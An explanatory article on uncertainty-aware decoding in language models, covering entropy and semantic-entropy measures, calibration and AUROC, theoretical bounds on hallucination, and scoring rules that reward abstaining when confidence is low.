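# Uncertainty-aware decoding for reducing confident errors in language model outputs

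## How a language model picks words, and how its uncertainty is measured

Uncertainty-aware decoding is a family of methods for generating text with a language model. At each position in a text, the model computes a probability for every possible next word fragment, and a decoding procedure uses those probabilities to pick words. An uncertainty-aware decoder also measures the model's uncertainty, either from the probabilities or from disagreement among several sampled answers. When uncertainty is high, it may pick a different word, explore other continuations, return another answer or decline to answer.

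Uncertainty-aware decoding is meant to reduce confident errors, which are wrong answers stated fluently and with no sign of doubt. Much of the literature calls these "hallucinations", a loose term that also covers text that conflicts with a source document. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) propose limiting the term to confident errors.

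Decoding methods are attractive because they don't change the trained model, but they can only work if uncertainty tends to be high where the answer is wrong. Testing this requires exact measures, and the ones in use disagree more often than you might expect from their similar names.

### From probabilities to text

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary holds somewhere between ten thousand and a few hundred thousand of them. At each step the model computes a score $z_v$, known as a logit, for every token $v$ in the vocabulary $V$, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

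$$p(v \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u \in V} e^{z_u}}$$

Here $x$ stands for the prompt and everything written so far. The decoder picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the next token. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

Aboulalaâ (2026) stresses in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that the model outputs a whole set of probabilities, and that picking a word from it is a separate decision. Training fits these probabilities to the frequencies in the training text, without checking that text against facts about the world. A high probability therefore indicates that a continuation is typical. Because typical continuations are often correct, the probabilities also carry some information about truth, but only indirectly.

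Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt always gives the same text. It can miss the most probable text because it chooses each token without considering what could follow. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the most probable continuation has probability 0.4 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding takes A and ends with a text of probability 0.24, although the text that begins with B has probability 0.36.

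Beam search partly fixes this problem. It keeps a fixed number of partial texts (the beam width), extends each by every possible token, and keeps the most probable results. With a width of two, it would keep both A and B in the example and find the better text. Beam search suits translation, where the input largely determines the output. In open-ended writing, the most probable text tends to be short, bland and repetitive, and Aboulalaâ reports that conversational systems have largely abandoned the method.

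Random sampling draws the next token in proportion to its probability. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a line of length 1, divided into one piece per token, with each piece as long as that token's probability. Thousands of these pieces are tiny and belong to implausible tokens. If they together make up 3% of the line at each step, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one implausible token, and the model will continue the text from there. Most systems therefore exclude the least probable tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p or nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, such as 0.9.

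Temperature, written $T$, changes the probabilities before the draw by dividing every logit by the same number:

$$p_T(v \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_{u \in V} e^{z_u/T}}$$

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and, for simplicity, that each city is one token. The model gives Canberra a probability of 0.60, Sydney 0.25 and Melbourne 0.15. At a temperature of 0.5, these probabilities become 0.81, 0.14 and 0.05. At a temperature of 2, they become 0.47, 0.30 and 0.23. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Temperature never changes the order of the candidates, so if Sydney had ranked first, no temperature would put Canberra above it.

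### Uncertainty at a single token

The standard measure of how widely the model spreads its probability at one step is token entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid x)\,\log p(v \mid x)$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and for three candidates it peaks at $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, when all three are equally likely. For the Australian example the sum is

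$$-(0.60 \ln 0.60 + 0.25 \ln 0.25 + 0.15 \ln 0.15) \approx 0.31 + 0.35 + 0.28 \approx 0.94 \text{ nats},$$

fairly close to the maximum, even though Canberra is more than twice as likely as its nearest rival.

Several cheaper relatives use the same probabilities. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?*, compared eight signals for correcting computer code during generation, six of which need only one pass through the model. The main formulas give these values for the same three candidates, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two largest probabilities:

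| Signal | Formula | Value at 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | $-\sum p_v \ln p_v$ | 0.94 |
| Negative log-likelihood of the top token | $-\ln p_1$ | 0.51 |
| Least confidence | $1 - p_1$ | 0.40 |
| Margin | $1 - (p_1 - p_2)$ | 0.65 |
| Gini impurity | $1 - \sum p_v^2$ | 0.56 |

For every signal, a higher value means more uncertainty, but the scales differ, so a threshold that works for one signal can't be used for another. Scoring a sentence also requires combining the values of its tokens. Averaging them measures the sentence's overall uncertainty, while taking the maximum picks out a single uncertain spot, such as a name or a date, that an average over many routine words would hide.

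Entropy also depends on temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, a common setting for factual answers, the probabilities of the three candidates above become roughly 0.9998, 0.0002 and almost zero, and the entropy drops from 0.94 to about 0.002 nats, although the model is unchanged. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas et al., 2026) reports this problem in twelve models that answer questions about images. Entropy computed at the low temperature used for answering was only weakly related to whether a short answer was right, and a second pass at a temperature of 1 recovered much of the lost information.

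### Uncertainty over a whole answer

An answer usually runs to more than one token. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the ones before, and in logarithms the product becomes a sum:

$$\log p(s \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Here $s$ is the answer, $s_i$ its $i$-th token, $s_{<i}$ the tokens before that one and $N$ the number of tokens. This is the sequence log probability. It punishes length, since every extra token adds a negative number. Four tokens at 0.8 each give −0.89, while twelve tokens at 0.9 each give −1.26, so the longer answer scores worse although the model gave each of its tokens more probability. Length normalization divides the sum by $N$:

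$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

The two answers now score −0.22 and −0.11, which reverses their order. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that dividing by length assumes longer answers are on average no more uncertain than shorter ones. In trivia questions with short reference answers, a long reply may be a sign that the model is uncertain, and the correction then removes useful information.

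A harder problem is that one answer has many wordings. Suppose the model now gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.5, "It's Canberra" 0.3 and "The capital is Canberra" 0.2. The entropy over these three strings is

$$-(0.5 \ln 0.5 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 1.03 \text{ nats}.$$

That is higher than the 0.94 nats in the earlier example, where the candidates were three different cities. Measuring uncertainty over strings therefore makes complete agreement about the answer look more uncertain than disagreement.

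Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy to deal with this. It sums the probabilities of all strings that share a meaning and computes the entropy over meanings:

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x), \qquad SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x)$$

where $c$ is a group of answers with the same meaning. The three Canberra phrasings form one group with probability 1, so the semantic entropy is zero. In an intermediate case from the same paper, "Paris" has 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over strings is 0.94 nats, and once the first two merge it falls to 0.33.

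Nobody can list every possible answer, so the method samples some, often around ten. A second model checks each pair for entailment, and two answers go into the same group if each implies the other, given the question. When Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generations by hand, their entailment checker was right about 93% of the time on one set of questions and 96% on another. Grouping errors can still make a good answer look uncertain. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes this happening with a question about when a television service was launched. Some samples gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998, and the checker put them in separate groups.

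The same paper describes a simpler variant, discrete semantic entropy, for services that do not provide token probabilities. It uses each group's share of the samples as that group's probability. If seven of ten sampled answers mean Canberra, two mean Sydney and one means Melbourne, the discrete semantic entropy is about 0.80 nats.

Semantic confidence is the share of the same samples that carry the most common meaning, 0.7 here, and is easier to interpret. In symbols, it is $\max_c p(c \mid x)$, estimated by counting. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, use it to test whether a model's probabilities over meanings match how often it is right. Semantic confidence ignores how the remaining samples divide up. If all three other answers had been Sydney, it would still be 0.7, but the entropy would fall from 0.80 to 0.61.

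### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A language model may spread probability over several tokens for two reasons. The prompt may allow several acceptable continuations, as "Name a French city" does. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and more knowledge would not remove it. The model may also lack the knowledge to answer a question that has only one correct answer, which is epistemic uncertainty.

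Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, separate the two with an ensemble, a set of models trained separately for the same task. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual models. The epistemic part is what remains when one subtracts that average from the entropy of their pooled prediction:

$$u_{al} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H_m, \qquad u_{ep} = H_{\text{pooled}} - u_{al}$$

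Their example has three models and three possible tokens. In the first case every model gives each token a third. In the second, each model puts 0.98 on one token and 0.01 on each of the others, but every model favours a different token. The pooled prediction is one third each in both cases, so the total entropy is identical:

| Case | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three models spread evenly | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
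| Each model nearly certain of a different token | 1.10 | 0.11 | 0.99 |

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) recommends abstaining when uncertainty is aleatoric, and looking the answer up or training further when it is epistemic. A decoder that treats aleatoric uncertainty as a warning sign will interfere with harmless choices of wording.

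Most systems have one model and no ensemble, and a single set of probabilities does not show why it is spread out. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) points out that semantic entropy, computed from one model, is formally the aleatoric part of uncertainty. The epistemic part requires an average over many possible sets of model weights, which is very hard to estimate when a model has billions of weights. Yet Farquhar and colleagues use semantic entropy to find answers that are wrong for lack of knowledge. Both positions hold because the formula keeps the weights fixed and counts any remaining spread as aleatoric, including spread that arose because the training data contained little about the topic, which is epistemic in the everyday sense.

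### Judging an uncertainty score

A confidence score is calibrated if its numbers match frequencies: of all the answers that receive 70% confidence, 70% are right. The usual summary is expected calibration error, which sorts the $N$ answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its size:

$$ECE = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

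AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring or halving all of them leaves it unchanged.

Calibration and the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones can each exist without the other. Yona and colleagues describe a score that assigns 0.6 to every answer from a model that is right 60% of the time. That score is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Conversely, a model might give ten answers, six of them right with a confidence of 0.99 and four wrong with a confidence of 0.95. Every right answer outranks every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1. But the average confidence is about 0.97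 and the accuracy is 0.6, which gives a calibration error of about 0.37 if all ten answers fall into one bin. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) gives an example in which no confidence exceeds 0.001 but the AUROC may still be perfect.

Researchers disagree about whether calibration or separation deserves more attention. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider calibration more useful in deployment. Yona and colleagues want evaluations to put separation first, because an average error rate does not identify which answers are wrong. For decoding, the second view is more convincing. A decoder that compares a score with a threshold can tolerate inflated scores, provided someone sets the threshold using labelled examples of the same kind of question. In the ten-answer example, a threshold of 0.97 would remove every error, but a threshold of 0.9, chosen because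 90% sounds safe, would remove none. Calibration matters more when a person reads the score, or when a system weighs how serious a mistake would be against how likely it is.

The practical test is to compare coverage with error rate. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and the error rate, also called selective risk, is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and, if the confidence score is useful, also lowers the error rate. Seifi and colleagues therefore report the largest coverage a method can reach while at most 20% of its answers are wrong.

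The share of right answers a system must withhold to reduce its errors depends on how well its uncertainty scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong on 25% of questions and had an AUROC of 0.71. To bring the error rate down to 5%, the system had to withhold 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 it still lost about 28%, and the loss became negligible only from 0.95 upwards. A different distribution of scores would change these figures, but they explain why an AUROC that sounds respectable can disappoint in practice.

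### Confident errors and high-certainty errors

"Confident" can describe what a reader sees or what the model computes, and treating these as the same thing causes a good deal of confusion. A confident error is a wrong answer worded without any doubt, regardless of the probabilities the model computed. A high-certainty error is a wrong answer for which the model's measured uncertainty is low.

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured confident errors. They put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, once in full and once with a key reference missing, and two raters coded the wording of the answers. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% against 40%), but using hedging to rank right answers above wrong ones gave an AUROC of only 0.56. The service that ran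 the models returned no token probabilities, so the study could not measure how many of the confident errors were also high-certainty errors.

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) studied the second kind, high-certainty errors. They measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that minimized the combined number of wrong answers above it and right answers below it. They included only questions that the model answered correctly and consistently under a plainer prompt, so the errors they studied are a subset of high-certainty errors. High certainty always depends on the chosen measure and threshold, whereas a confident error is identified from the text alone.

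Confident wording and high certainty often do not occur together. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one, depending on the random draw. If a wrong reply is stated without hedging, it is a confident error but not a high-certainty one, because sampling several replies reveals the disagreement. If the model had learned a common misconception from its training data, every sample would repeat it and the entropy would be close to zero, but the reader would see the same kind of sentence. A wrong answer can also be high-certainty without being confident, if the model attaches "possibly" to the same wrong name every time.

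A decoder that uses the model's uncertainty can help with the sotorasib error but not with the misconception, where the model is consistently wrong. Farquhar and colleagues likewise intend their method for arbitrary errors, not consistent ones. Even a perfectly calibrated model makes some high-certainty errors. About one in twenty of the answers it gives with 95% confidence will be wrong, and its probabilities don't show which. How much such methods can achieve therefore depends on how a given model's confident errors divide between high and low certainty, which has to be measured.

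### Where a decoder can act on doubt

A decoder can respond to uncertainty as early as the individual token. When entropy is high at the current step, it can lower the temperature, penalize some candidates or reweight them, then continue generating. This takes little computation, but the decoder has to act before the rest of the sentence is written. In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, Huang (2026) notes that once the wrong person's name is in the text, adjusting later tokens may only produce a fluent sentence about the wrong person.

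Changing the search avoids that problem. The decoder can keep several continuations open at an uncertain step, or return to an earlier point and write a different continuation. The code-generation system of Wu and colleagues runs the unfinished program to detect errors, and the error message usually shows where the error is. When the message gives no usable location, or the same spot keeps failing, the decoder goes back to the statement with the highest uncertainty and regenerates from there. Prose can rarely be tested this way, so a decoder for prose has to rely more on uncertainty.

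A system can also generate several complete answers and return the one with the most common meaning or the best score. This takes more computation than generating one answer, but it lets the system compare meanings, which it can't judge from a single token. If the right answer is rare among the samples, or absent, the comparison will favour a wrong one.

Finally, a system can decide whether to answer at all by comparing semantic entropy or confidence with a threshold. If the answer fails this test, the system can decline to give it, ask for clarification, or look for evidence before trying again. Of these options, only declining can remove a confident error without finding the right answer, but it also withholds every correct answer that fails the test.

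## What theory says about acting on uncertainty

There is a mathematical reason to expect a base model's semantic confidence, the share of its sampled answers that have the most common meaning, to match how often that answer is right. This holds even though a base model is trained only to predict the next token, not to report how likely its answers are to be right, and one answer can be worded in many ways. The same mathematics explains why base models produce false statements, and it limits what a decoder can do about them.

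### How training on tokens can calibrate meanings

Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of $-\ln p(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is the text that actually followed $x$. Suppose that on a large set of questions a model's semantic confidence is 0.70, but its favoured answer is right only 60% of the time. Multiply the probability of every wording of the favoured answer by 0.643 and rescale so that all the probabilities sum to 1. The confidence is now 0.60, and the average loss has fallen by

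$$0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} - 0.6 \ln\frac{0.7}{0.6} \approx 0.115 - 0.092 \approx 0.023 \text{ nats per question.}$$

So this miscalibrated model could have improved its loss by a very simple change. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Let $c$ be the semantic confidence on a question and $\tau$ any function that assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each confidence level. The reweighted model is

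$$p_\tau(z \mid x) \propto \begin{cases} p(z \mid x)\,e^{\tau(c)} & \text{if } z \text{ has the most likely meaning,} \\ p(z \mid x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A model is perfectly calibrated in its semantic confidence if and only if no choice of $\tau$ lowers its expected loss. This theorem holds for every model, every way of grouping answers into classes, and every distribution of questions.

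The proof starts with a very weak reweighting, which changes the loss at the rate $\mathbb{E}[\tau(c)(c - a)]$, where $a$ is 1 if the favoured answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a calibrated model, $a$ averages to $c$ at every confidence level $c$, so the rate is zero for every $\tau$. Because the loss is convex in the strength of the reweighting, a zero rate means the loss is already at its minimum. If the model is miscalibrated at some level, a $\tau$ with the right sign at that level lowers the loss.

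Real models are only approximately calibrated, and Nakkiran and colleagues also prove an approximate version of their result. It implies that if a model has a calibration error of $e$, reweighting can lower its cross-entropy loss by at least $2e^2$ nats. For an error of 0.1, that is at least 0.02 nats, close to the 0.023 in the example. Because the error is squared, the guarantee is rather loose for small errors. A model whose loss is within 0.005 nats of the best reweighting can still have a calibration error of 0.05.

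Showing that any actual model is calibrated requires two more claims, for which Nakkiran and colleagues have partial proofs and a conjecture.

One assumption is that, after training, no reweighting a base model could easily learn would lower its loss much. A theorem for a simplified setting supports this, and so does ordinary practice, since developers watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises.

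The other claim concerns which reweightings are easy to learn. A language model can't adjust the probability of a whole answer directly, because it writes one token at a time. To make "Canberra" answers less likely overall, it has to adjust the first token, before it has settled on a wording. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the required adjustment has a simple form:

$$p_\tau(v \mid x, z_{<i}) \propto p(v \mid x, z_{<i})\,\bigl[1 + (e^{\tau(c)} - 1)\,g(v)\bigr]$$

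Here $g(v)$ is the probability that the answer will end up with the favoured meaning if the next token is $v$. In the example above, $e^{\tau(c)}$ is 0.643. If the favoured meaning is Canberra, the token "Canberra" has a $g$ of 1, so its weight is 0.643. "Sydney" has a $g$ of 0 and keeps a weight of 1. "The", which could begin either answer, might have a $g$ of 0.7 and a weight of 0.75. A small circuit can compute the adjustment from $c$ and $g$, but there is no proof that training would produce one.

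The resulting conjecture is that a base model will be calibrated over meanings if it can easily predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will divide among meanings. It doesn't have to predict which answer is right, so researchers can test the condition without labelled answers. They can train a small add-on to predict this division directly and check how close it gets.

### Which models should be calibrated

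The condition should usually hold for base models that answer in a phrase or a sentence, and the measurements by Nakkiran and colleagues are mostly consistent with this. The prediction does not depend on the phrasing or on the size of the model. A small model may be wrong about most questions and still be calibrated if its confidence is correspondingly low.

Whether the argument applies to a post-trained model depends on how it was trained. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, keeps the cross-entropy loss, so the argument still applies. Reinforcement learning and training on human preferences replace that loss, so the argument is no longer a reason to expect calibration, although it doesn't rule it out. Overconfidence is more likely, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a model accurately assigns one answer a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, and training rewards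 each right answer with one point. Sampling answers in proportion to their probabilities earns $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$ points on average, while always giving the first answer earns 0.70. Training for reward pushes the model towards always giving the first answer, so its semantic confidence approaches 1 even though that answer is still right only 70% of the time.

A decoder can compensate for inflated confidence by moving its threshold, but only if right answers still score above wrong ones. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, found that training can disrupt this order. They studied Group Relative Policy Optimization, which samples several answers to a question and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. After this training, wrong answers often had higher average token probabilities than right ones. Wang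 and colleagues prove that this happens because the method ignores the model's uncertainty when it computes each answer's advantage over the group. The problem isn't inherent in reinforcement learning, since a modified objective improved the calibration of their 1.5-billion-parameter model by up to 15%, with accuracy comparable to or better than the standard method's.

Step-by-step reasoning should break the mechanism even in base models, because on a hard mathematics problem a model usually cannot predict its final answer before it has written the reasoning trace. The theory does not determine whether the model will then be overconfident or underconfident. It would be underconfident if, for example, 60% of the sampled traces on every problem reached the right result and the rest scattered among different mistakes. The most common answer would almost always be right, but its semantic confidence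 would be only 0.6. Nakkiran and colleagues report this pattern for base models on school mathematics. In this example, voting among the traces would work very well, while abstaining below a confidence of 0.75 would discard mostly correct answers.

Several limits apply even where the theory predicts calibration:

- The model matches the text it learned from, which may itself be wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect calibration on questions chosen because people commonly get them wrong.
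- The prediction covers only the most likely meaning. Semantic entropy uses the probabilities of all the meanings, and the authors consider calibration of the full set too strong a property to expect.
- Calibration is an average over a set of questions. A model could be overconfident about medicine and underconfident about geography and still look calibrated on a mixture of both. Holding within each subject requires that the model can also tell the subjects apart.
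- The probabilities must be the model's own, at a temperature of 1. A lower temperature usually raises the confidence without making the answer any more likely to be true.

### Why calibrated models produce false statements

A calibrated base model will make some errors, because a model that imitates its training text also makes the kinds of statements it hasn't learned well. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make this precise by relating the task of writing a valid statement to the task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

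They divide all plausible texts into a set $\mathcal{V}$ of valid ones and a set $\mathcal{E}$ of errors, and assume that the training text contains no errors at all. The judging task draws half its texts from the training distribution and half uniformly from $\mathcal{E}$. Any language model can serve as the judge: call a text valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, and invalid otherwise. If $err$ is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, and $err_{iiv}$ the share of texts it misjudges (the letters stand for "is it valid"), then

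$$err \ge 2\,err_{iiv} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

The factor of 2 is easiest to see for errors that the model misjudges as valid. Each makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the judging task, but the model generates it with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, more than twice as much. The model can also misjudge valid texts by giving them too little probability. If such texts make up 20% of the training distribution, a calibrated model gives about 20% of its own probability to texts below the threshold. The valid texts there have a total probability of at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$, since none has a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, and the rest of the 20% goes to errors.

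The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration at this one threshold. It is the difference between the total probability that the model assigns to texts above the threshold and the total that the training distribution assigns to them. If $\delta$ were large in a base model, multiplying the probabilities above the threshold by a common factor would lower the loss. This is the same argument that Nakkiran and colleagues make, but with a cruder reweighting.

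The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Kalai and colleagues model these as questions whose right answers are drawn at random from many candidates, so that knowing one person's birthday is no help with another's. The important quantity is the singleton rate $sr$: the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples $N$. By an old statistical result that goes back to Alan Turing, this rate estimates how often the next example would concern a fact absent from the data. With a probability of at least 99%,

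$$err + \delta \ge sr - \left(\frac{2}{W} + \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}\right),$$

where $W$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any of the questions, 364 if they all ask for birthdays. Kalai and colleagues summarize the bound by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. That is a fair approximation only for very large datasets. With $\delta$ at zero and a singleton rate of 20%, a hundred million examples give a lower bound of about 18%, a million give under 8%, and ten thousand give no information.

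An earlier version of the bound, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), did not cover questions or the option of saying "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) restates that version and points out that, with the fewest assumptions about how probable individual facts are, it becomes uninformative once the training corpus is large relative to the number of unseen statements.

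For a decoder, the most useful part of the 2025 analysis is its example of a calibrated model that nearly reaches the lower bound. This model memorizes every fact it has seen. On an unseen birthday, it abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise picks a date uniformly at random. Nearly all these guesses are wrong, but the model is highly uncertain about them, giving each date a probability of at most 1/365. A decoder could therefore detect and withhold the errors that calibration forces on this model. However, the theorem does not require models to spread their guesses this evenly, and real models may not.

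The theorem also applies to a model combined with a decoder, provided $\delta$ is computed for the final output. If the decoder replaces uncertain birthdays with "I don't know", the output no longer matches the training distribution, $\delta$ grows, and the lower bound falls. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. A system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, instead reduced false statements through training, by deliberately miscalibrating models to concentrate probability on well-learned facts. However, miscalibration alone does not guarantee fewer errors. A model that confidently invents one birthday for each unfamiliar person also has a large $\delta$ and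 is almost always wrong.

The argument about rare facts does not explain some well-known errors. Most capitals appear many times in training text, so their singleton rate is zero and the bound does not account for a model that names Sydney as Australia's capital. Book and article titles also tend to appear repeatedly, yet invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models represent such facts poorly, which is plausible, but the singleton bound cannot show it. Real facts also follow more patterns than the derivation assumes. However, the assumption of error-free training text makes the bound conservative, because real corpora contain falsehoods that a model can copy.

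### Why scoring rewards guessing, and when to answer

Developers could use post-training to make a model abstain where the base model would guess, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess that might be right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining, even a birthday guess with a 1 in 365 chance. Of ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, only WildBench could give partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

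Their remedy is to attach a price to errors and state it in the question. Choose a threshold $t$ between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, and that simplifies to $p > t$. So the rule is to answer only if confidence exceeds $t$.

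At $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3 points. An answer with a confidence of 0.70 has an expected score of $0.70 - 0.30 \times 3 = -0.20$, so the system should abstain. With a confidence of 0.80 the expected score is +0.20, and it should answer. (The 2025 text misprints this penalty as 2, which would make the answer at 0.70 worth +0.10 and reverse the decision.)

The rule assumes that confidence equals the probability of being right. If a post-trained model assigns 0.80 confidence to answers that are right 70% of the time, a system that follows the rule will answer and lose 0.20 points per question on average. The system then needs a threshold set on labelled examples. With enough examples, some methods can guarantee a limit on the error rate.

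Suppose a calibrated model faces 100 questions, half with a confidence of 0.95 and half with 0.70. The same decoder looks good or bad depending on the scoring:

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Score without penalty | Score at $t = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 82.5 | 17.5 | 82.5 | 30 |
| Answer only above 0.75 | 47.5 | 2.5 | 47.5 | 40 |

Abstaining removes 15 errors but also 35 right answers. It would greatly lower the score on a benchmark that counts only right answers, but raise it on one that deducts 3 points per error.

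An experiment with four models released in 2025 shows the same conflict. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the argument, reports a test of a simple form of uncertainty-aware decoding on 4,326 factual questions. The model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and the system abstained if they did not. The accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 71% to 61%, but its average score with a 1-point penalty for each wrong answer rose from 0.43 to 0.52. The other three models also lost accuracy and gained on the penalized score. When the questions stated the penalty, the method improved all four models' scores at every penalty. Without the method, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

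The scoring argument is weaker as an explanation of how models came to guess. The mathematics shows that guessing is the best strategy for a test-taker who wants points. Developers do use scores from these benchmarks when they choose data and methods, but the mathematics does not show that this selection made models guess. Outside a test, users rarely state a threshold, and the right one depends on the subject. Kalai and colleagues note that an invented acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator. Someone has to choose $t$, and the theory does not provide a way to do it.

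### What a different choice of answer can gain

If a system must always answer, calibration itself sets a floor under its error rate. Take a fully calibrated model, one whose probabilities match frequencies for every answer as well as for the most likely one, and suppose its best answer has a probability of 0.7. A decoding rule, however elaborate, ends up giving each answer $a$ with some probability $q(a)$. If it has only the model's distribution to go on, its chance of being right is

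$$\sum_a q(a)\,p(a) \le \max_a p(a) = 0.7.$$

Any such rule errs at least 30% of the time on questions of this kind. Changing the temperature, penalizing uncertain tokens or searching through more continuations can't reduce the error rate below 30%, but these methods can still help a system that starts above it. For example, if the only other answer has a probability of 0.3, random sampling errs 42% of the time, and always choosing the likelier answer reduces that to 30%.

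A system can get below the floor by abstaining or by using information the distribution lacks, such as a retrieved document or a program's output. Letting the model reason first can also help, because this produces a new distribution over answers. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which spells out the word letter by letter before answering, reliably counts one.

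A model's uncertainty may be perfectly accurate and still not indicate the right answer if the model lacks the necessary information. Kalai and colleagues use the example of an older kind of model that predicts each word from only the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He". The model uses only "out of" in both cases, so it can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, and it errs at least half the time if the two prompts are equally common. A decoder could detect an even split and abstain, but it would have no basis for choosing between the two completions.

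The floor of 30% concerns meanings, and ordinary decoders choose among strings. That difference leaves a real opportunity. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia gives these probabilities:

| String | Probability | Meaning | Probability of the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sydney" | 0.40 | Sydney | 0.40 |
| "Canberra" | 0.35 | Canberra | 0.60 |
| "It's Canberra" | 0.25 | Canberra | 0.60 |

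Greedy decoding always answers "Sydney", the most likely string, even though the most likely meaning is Canberra, the correct answer. Lowering the temperature makes the error more frequent. If the three strings begin with different tokens and the first token determines the rest, "Sydney" appears in 40% of samples at a temperature of 1, 46% at 0.5 and 58% at 0.25. Grouping the answers by meaning before choosing gives Canberra. If the model is fully calibrated over meanings, then across many questions with these probabilities, choosing the most likely string is right 40% of the time and choosing the most likely meaning is right 60% of the time.

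Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) described this problem for multiple-choice questions in *Surface Form Competition*. A model may split its probability between "computer" and "PC" even though only one of them is an answer option. The paper's correction reweights each option by how likely it is in that kind of task before the model sees the question.

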